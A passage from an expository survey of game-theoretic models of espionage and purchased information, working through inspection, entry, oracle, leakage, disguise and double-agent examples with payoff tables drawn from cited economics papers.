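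In the other split, entrants either buy the signal or stay out without buying it. These options are equally good when 0.8 − φ = 0, so 80% of incumbents plan to fight. Very few entrants need to buy. For example, if an entrant that means to stay out enters by accident one time in a hundred, accommodating has a slight advantage, and fewer than one purchase for every 200 entrants is enough to cancel it. If the share of incumbents planning to fight fell below 80%, more entrants would buy, and fighting would become the better plan again.

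| | Everyone accommodates | 20% fight | 80% fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants that buy | 0 | 30% | almost none |
| What the other entrants do | enter | enter | stay out |
| Entrant's payoff | 1 | 0.6 | about 0 |
| Incumbent's payoff | 1 | 1.09 | about 4 |

Entrants do worse in both splits than when nobody could spy. In the third column, the mere possibility of a check gives incumbents nearly as much as a binding commitment to fight would.

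### Three findings about two-by-two games

Solan and Yariv state three further results for games in which each player has two choices.

**The price affects whether the buyer purchases information, but not what it purchases.** This result covers "non-degenerate" games. In the 20% split above, the 30% purchase rate depends only on the incumbent's payoffs and the signal's accuracy. If the price rose from 0.1 to 0.3, entrants would buy just as often, but the share of fighters would double to 40%. Above a price of 0.4, entrants would not buy at all. As in the inspection game, the observed player's payoffs determine how much observation is needed.

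The same thing can happen when the buyer chooses among several accuracies. In the weak-penalty inspection game, which has a deterrence threshold of 80%, suppose a signal of accuracy α costs 2.5(α − ½)². The regulator then always buys a signal that is exactly 80% accurate, and the agent violates 16.7% of the time. If the multiplier rises from 2.5 to 3, the regulator still buys exactly 80% accuracy, but violations rise to 26.7%. At a multiplier of 1.5, the regulator buys 92.5% accuracy in about 86% of cases. It inspects 80% of violations at all three prices, but the accuracy it buys stays constant over only part of the price range. How literally to take the finding therefore depends on which signals the regulator can buy.

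**The buyer always follows the signal, even though it can be wrong.** In the 20% split, about 31% of "fight" signals are wrong, yet the entrant stays out after every one. Like the regulator, it would not pay for a signal that it could ignore at no loss. For the same reason, it never randomises after a signal. An entrant that was indifferent after "fight" would lose nothing by always entering without buying the signal, and one that was indifferent after "accommodate" would lose nothing by always staying out.

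The argument requires the information to have a positive price. In Barrachina Monfort's model of a monopolist that may expand its capacity, the entrant already owns its intelligence system and uses it for free. If the system is accurate enough, an entrant that receives a signal of "no expansion" still stays out with a significant probability. Because the entrant has no purchase decision to randomise, it must randomise its entry decision after seeing the signal to keep the monopolist indifferent.

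**In chain-store games, espionage occurs in some equilibrium if and only if the observed player would gain from moving first.** This is the case exactly when the perfect equilibrium payoff differs from the Stackelberg payoff with the observed player as leader. Espionage need not occur in every equilibrium, because the original pure equilibrium survives.

Information is worth buying only if incumbents differ in their plans, and they differ only if fighting and accommodating give them the same payoff. Fighting benefits an incumbent only by keeping entrants out. If an incumbent earned 0.5 instead of 4 from a market without entrants, it would rather share the market, so it would never plan to fight and an entrant would have nothing to learn. An entrant would also have nothing to learn if a price war were more profitable than sharing, because every incumbent would then fight. In both cases, the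 incumbent would gain nothing by moving first.

The higher the payoff from an empty market, the less accurate the signal has to be. If that payoff is 4, a signal that is at least 57% accurate can support espionage if it is cheap enough. The required accuracy rises to 67% for a payoff of 2 and 92% for a payoff of 1.1. With a less accurate signal, too many fighters face entry by mistake, and fighting always yields less than accommodating.

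### Learning and commitment

Espionage has a direct effect, which is what the buyer learns, and an indirect effect, which is how the observed player responds to being spied on. The two can work against each other. *Strategically Acting on Information* compares the indirect effect to a first-mover advantage. In an entry game, an incumbent's threat to fight is useless if nobody can see whether the incumbent means it, and espionage lets some entrants see.

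In the chain-store example, the indirect effect outweighs the direct one. When every incumbent accommodates, the entrant already knows what it will face, so a signal gives it no new information. Making the signal available can affect the entrant only by changing what incumbents do, and any such change hurts the entrant.

In other games the power to commit helps both sides. Suppose a customer chooses whether to order from a supplier. Without an order, both get 0. If the supplier plans to be honest, an order gives each of them 1. If it plans to cheat, an order gives it 2 and the customer −1. When the customer has no information about the plan, the supplier would cheat, so the customer does not order.

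With the same signal as before, 90% accurate at a price of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which 80% of suppliers are honest. The customer buys the signal 59% of the time and otherwise orders without looking. The customer's payoff rises from 0 to 0.6 and the supplier's from 0 to 0.94. Both are still below the 1 that each would get if all suppliers were honest and customers ordered without checking. This matches Solan and Yariv's finding, as reported by Barrachina Monfort, that espionage sometimes makes both players strictly better off but does not guarantee an efficient outcome. The old equilibrium, in which suppliers cheat and nobody orders, still exists.

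The commitment effect requires the observed player to know about the spying. *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, 2014) finds that a monopolist benefits from an entrant's espionage if both firms know how precise the intelligence is. If only the entrant knows the precision, more precise intelligence benefits the entrant, and the monopolist is best off when the entrant does not spy.

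Wolfstetter (2016) studies a spy who reveals a competing firm's price, and there too the results depend on whether both firms know of the spy. Espionage can benefit both firms. A firm with low costs would prefer not to be spied on, but even if it knows who the spy is, it never gains by firing them, because the dismissal would change what its rival believes.

### Whether noise destroys the advantage of moving first

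If a visible plan works like a first move, it matters how clearly the other side sees it. Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a tiny chance of error in observing the first move can remove the first mover's advantage. Suppose the customer always receives a free signal of the supplier's plan that is 99% accurate, and both are certain that the supplier will be honest. If the signal indicates "cheat", the customer concludes that the signal is wrong and orders anyway. The supplier can therefore cheat and collect 2, so honesty cannot be a pure equilibrium, however small the chance of error. In the only pure equilibrium, the customer does not order, just as if it saw no signal.

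Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on considering only pure equilibria. They showed that there is also a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the first mover's preferred one as the error shrinks, and they argued for selecting it. In the example, the supplier cheats 1% of the time. A "cheat" signal is then as likely to be wrong as right, so the customer is willing to randomise after seeing one. The customer orders after 49% of these signals, which leaves the supplier indifferent between honesty and cheating. The supplier's payoff is 0.995, compared with 1 under perfect observation. At 90% accuracy, the supplier cheats 10% of the time and gets 0.94.

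The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is over which equilibrium to expect. Bagwell argues that an observer who is certain of the plan will disregard contrary evidence. In the mixed equilibrium, the observed player departs from its usual plan just often enough that the evidence still matters. The equilibria with espionage have the same structure, because nobody would pay for a signal if every observed player had the same plan. They therefore support van Damme and Hurkens's view that commitment can still be possible when observation is noisy, but they don't show that players will reach the mixed equilibrium when a pure one also exists.

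### Leaked strategies in repeated games

Repetition can remove this ambiguity. Akihiko Matsui's *Information Leakage Forces Cooperation* (1989) considers two players who repeat a game many times, one of whom has a small chance of detecting the other's strategy perfectly and revising its own in response. Revising has a cost. According to Barrachina Monfort's summary, if that cost is infinitesimal and only one player spies, every subgame perfect equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. This holds for any positive chance of a leak. If both players can spy, it holds only when the chance is small enough.

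A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a rare leak can have such a large effect. Suppose both players always defect, although both would gain from cooperating. The observed player can change its strategy so that it defects until the other player makes some unusual opening move, and cooperates from then on. If the strategy does not leak, the other player never makes the move, and the change does not affect play. If it does leak, the other player learns that the move would bring cooperation and makes it, and both gain. A player whose strategy might leak therefore has a reason to make this change, so permanent defection is not an equilibrium.

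The argument relies on the leak revealing a whole response policy, because information about the next act alone would show only another defection. The leak must also be accurate. In Matsui's game, the spying player either detects the strategy perfectly or learns nothing, so it never acts on a false report.

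## Paying for a chance of certain information

Some sources deliver either the truth or nothing, unlike a noisy signal, which always arrives but is sometimes wrong. For example, a company that hires a spy to steal a competitor's files pays whether or not the spy succeeds, but stolen files are unlikely to contain false information. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) models such a source as an "oracle".

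The buyer pays an amount x. With probability I(x), which increases with x, the oracle correctly reveals the opponent's choice. Otherwise it gives no answer. If the opponent randomises, the oracle reveals which choice came up. The opponent knows the function I but does not see the payment or the answer. Only one player has an oracle, since two players could not each wait for the other to choose first.

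### Building the combined game

In Young and Belmonte's first example, each player picks Low or High. The buyer wins 1 from the opponent if both pick Low, 2 if both pick High, and nothing if they differ. Without an oracle, each player picks Low two-thirds of the time, and the buyer wins 0.67 on average.

A buyer that receives an answer will match the opponent's choice, whatever it had meant to do. So the buyer really decides only how much to pay and what to play if the oracle is silent. Let M be the original payoff table, which applies after silence. Let R be the table that applies after an answer, in which every cell of a column holds the result of the buyer's best reply to that column. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of an answer, is

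(1 − I)M + IR.

In the example, this gives the following table, with the buyer's payoff first and the payment x left out.

| | Opponent picks Low | Opponent picks High |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer picks Low if the oracle is silent** | 1, −1 | 2I, −2I |
| **Buyer picks High if the oracle is silent** | I, −I | 2, −2 |

The value of information, V, is the buyer's average payoff after an answer minus its average payoff after silence. When the opponent picks Low two-thirds of the time, the buyer averages 4/3 after an answer and 2/3 after silence, so V is 2/3. An extra percentage point of answers is then worth about 0.0067. The cost of that percentage point depends on the slope of I, written I′(x), which is the extra chance of an answer per extra unit of money. The buyer keeps raising its payment until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

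V × I′(x) = 1.

Young and Belmonte's first theorem states that a payment and a pair of choices form an equilibrium exactly when this equation holds and the choices are an equilibrium of the combined table. (The equation applies to payments above zero that buy less than a certain answer. If even the first unit of money brings in less than it costs, the buyer pays nothing.)

As with noisy signals, a pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium. V is zero when the opponent's choice is certain, so the buyer pays nothing.

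The theorem assumes that I, the chance of an answer, never falls as the payment x rises, and that the slope of I never increases. These assumptions lose no generality, because a buyer would never pay more for a lower chance of an answer and can smooth out any jump in I by randomising between two payments.

### Three cases

The slope has to be 3/2 for the buyer to stop at V = 2/3. Young and Belmonte illustrate the possible outcomes with three oracle functions, and the amounts below follow from their formulas.

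| I(x) | Payment | Chance of an answer | Buyer picks Low if silent | Opponent picks Low | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(x + 1) − 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 67% | 0.67 |
| √x | 0.11 | 33% | 83% | 67% | 0.78 |
| 2√x | 0.06 | 50% | 100% | 88% | 0.94 |

With the first function, the slope starts at 1/2 and only falls, so information is too expensive and nothing changes.

With the second, the slope falls to 3/2 when the payment reaches 1/9. The opponent still picks Low two-thirds of the time, although the oracle now exposes its choice in a third of games. The opponent loses twice as much when the oracle exposes High as when it exposes Low. To keep the opponent willing to pick both, the buyer has to punish Low more often when the oracle is silent, and picks Low in 83% of those games.

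This compensation reaches its limit when the chance of an answer is 50%. The buyer then always picks Low after silence, and the opponent loses 1 on average from either choice. If the chance were any higher, the opponent would do worse with High whatever the buyer did, and so would always pick Low. The buyer would then know the choice in advance and have no reason to pay.

With the third function, the slope at a 50% chance is still 4, so more information would be worth buying if V were 2/3. The buyer stops at 50% only because the opponent picks High less often, one time in eight, which lowers V to 1/4.

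### Nodes and taking turns

A choice is dominated if another choice does at least as well whatever the other player does, and better in at least one case. As the chance of an answer changes, one of the opponent's choices may become dominated or stop being dominated. Young and Belmonte call a chance at which this happens a "node". The 50% chance in the first example is a node. They prove that if a choice becomes dominated as the chance rises, it stays dominated, so each choice has at most two nodes.

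The second example adds a third option, and the buyer wins 4 if both players pick it. Without an oracle, both players choose the options worth 1, 2 and 4 with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The oracle function is I(x) = √(sx), where a higher s means cheaper information.

| s | Chance of an answer | Opponent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | rises from 0 to 20% | stay the same |
| 0.35 to 0.6 | stays at 20% | the option worth 4 falls from 1/7 to 0 |
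| 0.6 to 1.5 | rises from 20% to 50% | stay the same |
| above 1.5 | stays at 50% | the option worth 2 becomes rarer |

Between nodes, the buyer randomises when the oracle gives no answer, so the opponent's probabilities must make the buyer indifferent between its choices at that point. Those probabilities do not depend on how often the oracle answers, so V stays constant and the buyer purchases more information as it gets cheaper.

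At a node, buying any more would make the opponent drop a choice altogether. The buyer holds the chance of an answer steady, which costs it less as s rises. But cheaper information also makes buying more attractive, and only a lower V can keep the buyer from buying more. The opponent therefore shifts away from the choice that loses most when exposed. Once the opponent has dropped that choice, the buyer starts buying more again.

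Young and Belmonte prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if three conditions hold. The combined table must have a single equilibrium at every chance of an answer except at nodes, the slope of I must always be falling, and V must never rise as the buyer pays more. The third condition always holds in a strictly competitive game, where whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. The inspection game also meets this condition, because V is constant up to its only node and zero beyond it, although the game is not strictly competitive, since both sides prefer compliance without an inspection to an inspected violation.

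If the source always answers and has a fixed price, the buyer can only choose how often to pay. I is then effectively a straight line, so its slope never falls. Equilibria with a purchase occur only at nodes, unless the price equals the value of the information. If it does, the buyer is equally happy with a range of amounts, and there are infinitely many equilibria.

### The inspection game with an oracle

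The following figures are calculated from the inspection game's payoff table, not taken from Young and Belmonte's paper. The oracle function is I(x) = √x, so a 10% chance of an answer costs 0.01 and a 50% chance costs 0.25.

When the regulator gets an answer, it inspects violators and leaves compliant agents alone. If it never inspects without an answer, a violation earns the agent (1 − I)b − I·f on average. This payoff is zero at I = b/(b + f), so the deterrence threshold is also the node. It is 20% under the strong penalty and 80% under the weak one.

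At the old violation rate of 20%, the regulator's average cost is 1 when it gets no answer and 0.2 when it gets one, so the value of an answer, V, is 0.8. The chance of an answer is I(x) = √x, which has slope 1/(2I), so V × I′(x) equals 1 when that chance is 40%.

Under the weak penalty, a 40% chance of information is below the node, so the regulator pays 0.16 for it and the agent still violates 20% of the time. If no information arrives, the regulator inspects two-thirds of the time, so a violator faces an inspection with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, which is the threshold.

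Under the strong penalty, the regulator cannot buy a 40% chance of an answer, because above 20% the agent would always comply and the answers would be worthless. It pays 0.04 for a 20% chance and never inspects when it gets no answer. An answer then saves the regulator 4 if the agent is violating and nothing if it is complying, so V is 4q, where q is the violation rate. The slope at this point is 2.5, so 4q × 2.5 = 1 and q = 10%.

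| | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the oracle | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Chance of an answer | 20% | 40% |
| Inspection rate after silence | 0 | 67% |
| Violation rate | 10% | 20% |
| Spending on inspections | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Average damage | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Regulator's payoff | −0.46 | −0.84 |

Both payoffs were −1 without information. The strong-penalty regulator gains because violations are rarer. The weak-penalty regulator suffers the same damage as before but cuts its spending on inspections from 0.80 to 0.48.

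The weak-penalty example also shows the two sides taking turns when the function is √(sx):

| s | Chance of an answer | Payment | Violation rate | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.08 | 20% | −0.92 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | −0.84 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.32 | 20% | −0.68 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.16 | 10% | −0.34 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.08 | 5% | −0.17 |

Violations start to fall only once s is above 2. Under the strong penalty, they start to fall at s = 0.5.

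### Silent and fallible sources compared

Under the weak penalty, a noisy signal with 70% accuracy and a price of 0.1 raised violations from 20% to 31.6%. A fair comparison with a source that is sometimes silent requires the same price and a matching quality. *Partial orders and contraction for BISO channels* (Hirche and Shaya, 2025) provides the match in terms of communication channels. A source that gives the true answer with probability 2α − 1 and is otherwise silent is at least as informative as a signal of accuracy α. Its buyer can imitate the noisy signal by tossing a fair coin whenever the source is silent, which gives the right answer with probability (2α − 1) + (1 − α) = α. The buyer of a noisy signal can't imitate the sometimes silent source, because they can't tell which reports are guesses.

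An accuracy of 70% thus corresponds to answers 40% of the time, and 90% to answers 80% of the time.

| | Strong penalty, 90% accurate | Strong penalty, answers 80% of the time | Weak penalty, 70% accurate | Weak penalty, answers 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of buying | 22% | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Violation rate | 8.1% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20% |
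| Regulator's payoff | −0.41 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.78 |

If the weak-penalty agent kept violating 20% of the time, each source would be worth 0.32 to the regulator before subtracting its price. The silent source is more informative, but at that violation rate the regulator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting after silence, so a coin toss would not lower its payoff. The difference between −1 and −0.78 therefore comes entirely from how the agent responds.

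The noisy signal misses some violators. A regulator that pays for a signal always follows it, so those violators go free, and the 70% signal catches too few to deter the agent.

If the regulator inspects whenever the oracle is silent, it catches every violator but also inspects some compliant agents. If it does nothing in those cases, it inspects no compliant agents but misses some violators. Under the weak penalty, it mixes the two responses so that it catches exactly 80% of violators. It is willing to mix only if the violation rate in silent cases is 20%. Since the oracle is equally likely to be silent whether the agent plans to violate or comply, the overall violation rate must also be 20%.

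Under the strong penalty, misses matter less because even a low chance of inspection deters violations. The main drawback of the noisy signal is false alarms, which lead to pointless inspections, so violations have to be more common before the signal is worth buying. If the 90% signal had the same misses but no false alarms, the violation rate would be 5.6% instead of 8.1%.

When inspections prevent only 80% of the damage, the regulator with weak penalties does worse with the 70% signal than with no signal. The matching silent source, at the same price, raises the regulator's payoff from −1.25 to −1.05 and leaves violations at 25%.

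Young and Belmonte point out another difference from Solan and Yariv's noisy signals, where the price determines whether the buyer purchases information but not how much. With an oracle, the amount rises gradually as the price falls, until it reaches a node. The weak-penalty regulator can buy more answers and inspect less after silence, keeping the total at 80%. A regulator that follows a noisy signal after every purchase cannot compensate in this way.

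### Does the source have to be infallible?

*Strategically Acting on Information* objects that treating a player as either perfectly informed or wholly uninformed is unrealistic. Many real sources are certainly somewhere in between, but the result under the weak penalty doesn't need perfect answers. Suppose the source still costs 0.1 and answers 40% of the time, but one answer in ten is wrong. The regulator raises its inspection rate after silence from 67% to 73%, violations stay at 20%, and the regulator's payoff falls from −0.78 to −0.84. So the regulator benefits mainly from knowing when the source has no information.

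The two kinds of source are also related. *On the degradations of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2026) describes the silent source as a random mixture of a perfect source and pure noise, in which the receiver knows which one it got. More generally, any source that treats the two plans symmetrically is equivalent to a random mixture of fallible signals in which the receiver knows the error rate of the one it got, as with an informant who says how sure they are. Hirche and Shaya measure how well a source distinguishes the plans, and prove that among symmetric sources with the same score, the silent source is the most informative and the plain noisy signal is the least informative.

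### Answers that arrive free or in plain sight

Young and Belmonte allow for an oracle that sometimes answers for free. Suppose the strong-penalty regulator learns the plan 21% of the time at no cost, perhaps from a whistleblower. A violation then earns the agent 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05, even if the regulator never inspects when the oracle gives no answer. The agent therefore always complies, and the regulator gets a payoff of 0 without having to inspect. Under the weak penalty, the regulator would have to learn the plan for free about 81% of the time to get the same result.

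A free noisy signal cannot achieve this because, as Bagwell argued, a regulator certain of compliance would dismiss each "violate" signal as a false alarm, which it can't do when the answer is never wrong.

The regulator can get much of this benefit from paid answers if the agent sees the payment before choosing a plan. With I(x) = √x, visibly buying a 21% chance under the strong penalty costs about 0.04 and leads to full compliance, so the regulator's payoff is −0.04, compared with −0.46 when it buys in secret. Under the weak penalty, visibly buying an 81% chance costs 0.66, for a payoff of −0.66, compared with −0.84 in secret.

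### When cheaper answers hurt the buyer

Cheaper answers never lower the regulator's payoff in these examples, but Young and Belmonte construct a game in which a lower price harms the buyer. The opponent can play a matching game or stay out. If it plays and the buyer matches its choice, the buyer gets 4 and the opponent loses 1. If the buyer fails to match, the buyer gets 0 and the opponent gains 2. If the opponent stays out, both get 0. Without an oracle, the opponent always plays, and the average payoffs are 2 for the buyer and 0.5 for the opponent.

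With I(x) = √(sx), the buyer's payoff rises to 2.33 as s, the chance of an answer, increases to 1/3. At that point the opponent no longer gains anything from playing, and as s rises further it stays out increasingly often. The buyer's payoff drops below 2 when s passes about 0.39 and falls to 0.78 at s = 1. The buyer would gain from promising to ignore the oracle, but it could not keep that promise.

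In the inspection game, the agent's safe choice is to comply, which is also what the regulator wants. The result could change if the agent had another safe choice that the regulator disliked, such as closing a useful business.

### Leaks that reveal part of a choice

Young and Belmonte's oracle reveals the opponent's whole choice when it answers. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies leaks that reveal only part of a choice. The observed player is a defender, who guards some sites and leaves others open, and an attacker may learn whether one particular site has a guard. The leak occurs with a fixed probability, and the attacker doesn't pay for it.

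In their example, the defender can guard two of four sites. Without a leak, its best average payoff is 0, which it gets by guarding sites 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and sites 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. The best payoff is lower if the attacker always learns whether site 1 has a guard. If the defender guards either sites 1 and 2 together or sites 3 and 4 together, the attacker can then infer the whole plan, and the payoff drops to −1.33. Randomising over all six possible pairs can protect each site as often as before while raising the payoff to −0.89. The defender does best, at −0.33, by always guarding site 1 and randomising only where to send the second guard, so that the attacker learns nothing from the leak.

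## How the agent can spoil the information

So far the agent has had no way to interfere with the signal. A real agent could change its plan after the source reports on it, make a violation look like compliance, or win over the source. The figures below come from the inspection game's payoff table unless I cite another work.

### Changing the plan after the signal

Plans often change for reasons that have nothing to do with the regulator, such as a budget cut. Suppose that a share r of the agents that end up violating had still planned to comply when the source looked, and that the same share of the agents that end up complying had planned to violate. The signal describes the earlier plan. It matches the final act if the signal was right and the plan held, or if the signal was wrong and the plan flipped. Its accuracy about the final act is therefore

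α(1 − r) + (1 − α)r = α − (2α − 1)r.

In the strong-penalty example, a 90% signal is worth 0.64 to the regulator at the old violation rate if plans never change. With changes it is worth 0.64 × (1 − 2r), which falls to the price of 0.2 when r is about 34%. Beyond that point the regulator stops buying. Violations rise steadily on the way there:

| Share of plans that change | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
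|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the final act | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Violation rate | 8.1% | 11.0% | 14.3% | 18.1% | 20% |

Under the weak penalty, a small increase in how often plans change can cause a large rise in violations. A signal that is 90% accurate and has a price of 0.1 keeps violations at 5.4% if plans never change. Once more than one plan in eight changes, accuracy falls below the deterrence threshold of 80%, and violations jump from about 9% to about 44%. The regulator therefore needs to know how stable plans are as well as how accurate its signal is. With the 70% signal, which is already below the threshold, changes of plan lower the violation rate, from 31.6% if plans never change to 24.3% if a fifth of them do.

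An agent that can change its plan at will can plan to comply, wait until the source has reported, and then violate. If changing the plan does not itself lower the agent's payoff, every agent that means to violate will do this, so every plan looks compliant and the signal carries no information. The regulator then stops buying it, and the game returns to the basic equilibrium.

Barrachina Monfort compares espionage with signalling games, in which an informed party sends a message and the receiver acts on it. In espionage, the observed party's action produces the message automatically, which makes the message believable. If the agent can freely change its plan after being observed, it can choose the message and the action separately, and the report becomes an unbacked claim. A source that observes the agent later catches more of these changes, but it must still report early enough for an inspection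 to prevent the damage.

### Disguising a violation

An agent may also be able to hide its plans from the source. Jelnov and colleagues give the example of a plant that stores its effluent and releases it in occasional bursts, hoping to escape a random inspection.

In the strong-penalty equilibrium, the regulator buys the 90% signal 2/9 of the time and inspects after every "violate". An open violation therefore faces a 20% chance of inspection and earns nothing on average. If the agent can make a violation look exactly like compliance, the source reports "violate" only 10% of the time, the chance of inspection falls to 2.2%, and the violation earns an average of 0.978 × 1 − 0.022 × 4 = 0.89. The disguise is therefore worth 0.89 to the agent, almost as much as the 1 it gains from a violation that isn't inspected. The agent gains the same amount by planning to comply and switching at the last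 minute.

If disguise costs more than 0.89, the old equilibrium still holds. If it costs less, the equilibrium fails, and the regulator cannot restore it by buying the signal more often. More purchases would stop the open violations and leave only disguised ones, which produce the same signal as compliance. The regulator would then have no reason to buy the signal.

In the new equilibrium, the agent sometimes complies, sometimes violates openly and sometimes violates in disguise. The regulator sometimes buys the signal, sometimes inspects without buying and sometimes does nothing. It will randomize between the last two only if the violation rate is c/d, so violations return to 20%.

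| Cost of disguise | 0.9 or more | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator buys the signal | 22% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Regulator inspects without buying | 0 | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| Violation rate | 8.1% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Regulator's payoff | −0.41 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Even a costly disguise therefore removes the signal's entire benefit. At a disguise cost of 0.8, the regulator still buys almost as often as before, and nearly half of its "violate" signals are still correct, so it would see little sign of the problem in its own records. The agent doesn't gain from the disguise either, because its average payoff stays at 0.

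Under the weak penalty, disguise undoes the harm that the 70% signal caused. If disguise costs less than 1.33, violations fall from 31.6% to 20%, and the regulator's payoff stays at −1.

A regulator that can commit to a policy keeps part of the signal's value. Under the strong penalty, with disguise at 0.4, it can announce that it will buy the signal in slightly more than 10% of cases and inspect outright in slightly more than 11%. This deters both open and disguised violations at a cost of about 0.14. With commitment, the cost is 0.07 if disguise is impossible and 0.20 if no signal is for sale.

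### Double agents

A source may have its own interests. Ho (2007), in *An Economic Analysis of Military Intelligence*, cites the Iraqi defectors, some of them possibly double agents, whose claims about biological weapons the United States presented to the UN Security Council. In Ho's model, country A suspects that country B has a new weapon and hires a spy to find out. Finding evidence takes effort that A cannot observe, and the spy cannot fake evidence if there is no weapon.

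The spy may do nothing and report that there was nothing to find. A can deal with this by paying extra for evidence. A harder problem is that a spy who has found evidence can sell it back to B, report "no weapon" to A, and collect money from both sides. To prevent this, A has to offer a reward at least as large as B's gain from keeping the secret. If that gain is high enough, hiring the spy is not worthwhile.

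The same contest arises in the inspection game. In both running examples, an agent caught planning a violation would pay up to b + f = 5 to turn a "violate" report into "comply". The true report saves the regulator only d − c = 4, so the agent can outbid the regulator. But Ho takes the weapon as given, whereas in the inspection game a publicly promised reward could deter the violation itself, so the regulator would seldom have to pay it.

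Ho also suggests that A hire two spies and pay the most to a spy who brings evidence when the other does not. B then has to bribe both to keep its secret. In one equilibrium, both spies find the evidence and only one sells out, so A still learns the truth, and pays less than it would to keep a single spy loyal. Barrachina Monfort reports a similar remedy from Ho's 2008 paper on private investigators, where the problem is called "double crossing".

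A lazy source does much less damage than one the agent controls, because the agent cannot exploit laziness it doesn't know about. In the strong-penalty example, if the source has a 10% chance of reporting "comply" without looking, violations rise only from 8.1% to 8.7%, and the signal stays worth its price until that chance reaches 69%. If instead one agent in ten controls the source and knows it, those agents always violate, total violations rise to 17.8%, and the regulator's payoff falls to −0.89. The regulator stops buying the signal if more than about 12% of agents have such control.

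In some markets, however, a possible double agent helps both sides. Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter (2021), in *Strategic Leaks in First-Price Auctions and Tacit Collusion*, consider two bidders who submit sealed bids, one of whom has a spy who sees the other's bid. Suppose the item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to each bidder. The average payoffs from their formulas are:

| | No spy | Loyal spy | Spy with a 50% chance of being a counterspy |
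|---|---|---|---|
| Observed bidder | 25 | 25 | 31 |
| Spying bidder | 25 | 50 | 38 |
| Seller | 25 | 0 | 6 |

If the spy is loyal, the observed bidder bids 0 and the spying bidder needs only to match it. A counterspy, who secretly works for the observed bidder, also reports a bid of 0, but that bidder may bid more. The spying bidder then does worse than with a loyal spy, but both bidders do better than without spying, and the seller earns less.

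*Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals’ Play under Incomplete Information* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2019) studies a firm that spies on a competitor's price. A counterspy reports the price that a high-cost firm would charge, to get the spying firm to raise its own. The spying firm is suspicious of the report but doesn't ignore it. Spying tends to raise prices, and the possibility of a counterspy weakens this tendency in one equilibrium but can strengthen it in another.

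Both results depend on gains that the two firms can share at the expense of the seller or the customers. The payoffs in the inspection game include no such gains, so a corrupted source only hurts the regulator.

### A state that may refuse inspection

Jelnov and colleagues study a state that may build a nuclear bomb and a rival that wants to stop it. The rival has imperfect intelligence, and the state has a chance to prove its innocence by opening its facilities to inspectors. Some states would lose little by opening them, but others would rather suffer an attack, perhaps because opening would make the government look weak. Only the state knows how much it would lose.

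1. The state builds a bomb, refrains but keeps its facilities closed, or refrains and opens them.
2. If the state opens its facilities, the rival does not attack, and the game ends.
3. If they stay closed, the rival receives a signal of "bomb" or "no bomb". Both sides know how accurate it is.
4. The rival attacks or does not attack.

In the article's numerical example, the payoffs are as follows, with the state's first.

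| | Rival attacks | Rival does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | 0, 0.7 | 1, 0 |
| **State refrains, stays closed** | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15, 1 |
| **State refrains, opens** | – | 0.15 minus the cost of opening, 1 |

The cost of opening is high in nine out of ten states and 0.015 in the rest. The article works through the 80% accuracy case. The other two columns below apply its formulas to the same payoffs.

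| Accuracy of the intelligence | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost state | opens | opens | stays closed |
| Chance that a closed state builds | 63% | 82% | 11% |
| Attack after "bomb" | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Attack after "no bomb" | 73% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Attacks, as a share of all cases | 78% | 73% | 18% |
| Payoff of a closed state | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| Rival's payoff | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

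The rival becomes less aggressive as its intelligence improves. The change is sharpest at a threshold of about 86% accuracy with these payoffs. (The article gives 82%, which does not fit its formula, but its building and attack rates for 80% accuracy are correct.) Above the threshold, a rival that always followed the signal would make building unprofitable. Bombs are therefore rare, so many "bomb" signals are false, and the rival sometimes holds back even after receiving one. Below the threshold, following the signal is not enough to deter the state, so the rival also attacks after some "no bomb" signals.

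When the intelligence is 80% accurate, a state that has not built a bomb and stays closed still faces a 37.5% chance of attack after a correct "no bomb" signal. Attacking is rational because 82% of closed states build a bomb and the intelligence misses one bomb in five, so the chance of a bomb after that signal is still 53%. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that this was arguably Saddam Hussein's position before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he had no weapons of mass destruction but did not cooperate fully with inspectors.

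The aggressive regime arises only if the state would lose more by missing a chance to build a bomb safely than by getting caught with one. Similarly, a signal can increase violations in the inspection game only if b is larger than f.

Within the aggressive regime, better intelligence makes building more likely, as the first two columns show. This follows from the article's own formula but contradicts the claim in its introduction that less reliable intelligence never makes building less likely. The bomb game is therefore closer to the weak-penalty inspection game than the introduction implies. In both, bad behaviour becomes more common as accuracy rises towards the threshold and then drops suddenly.

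### When the state can disrupt the intelligence

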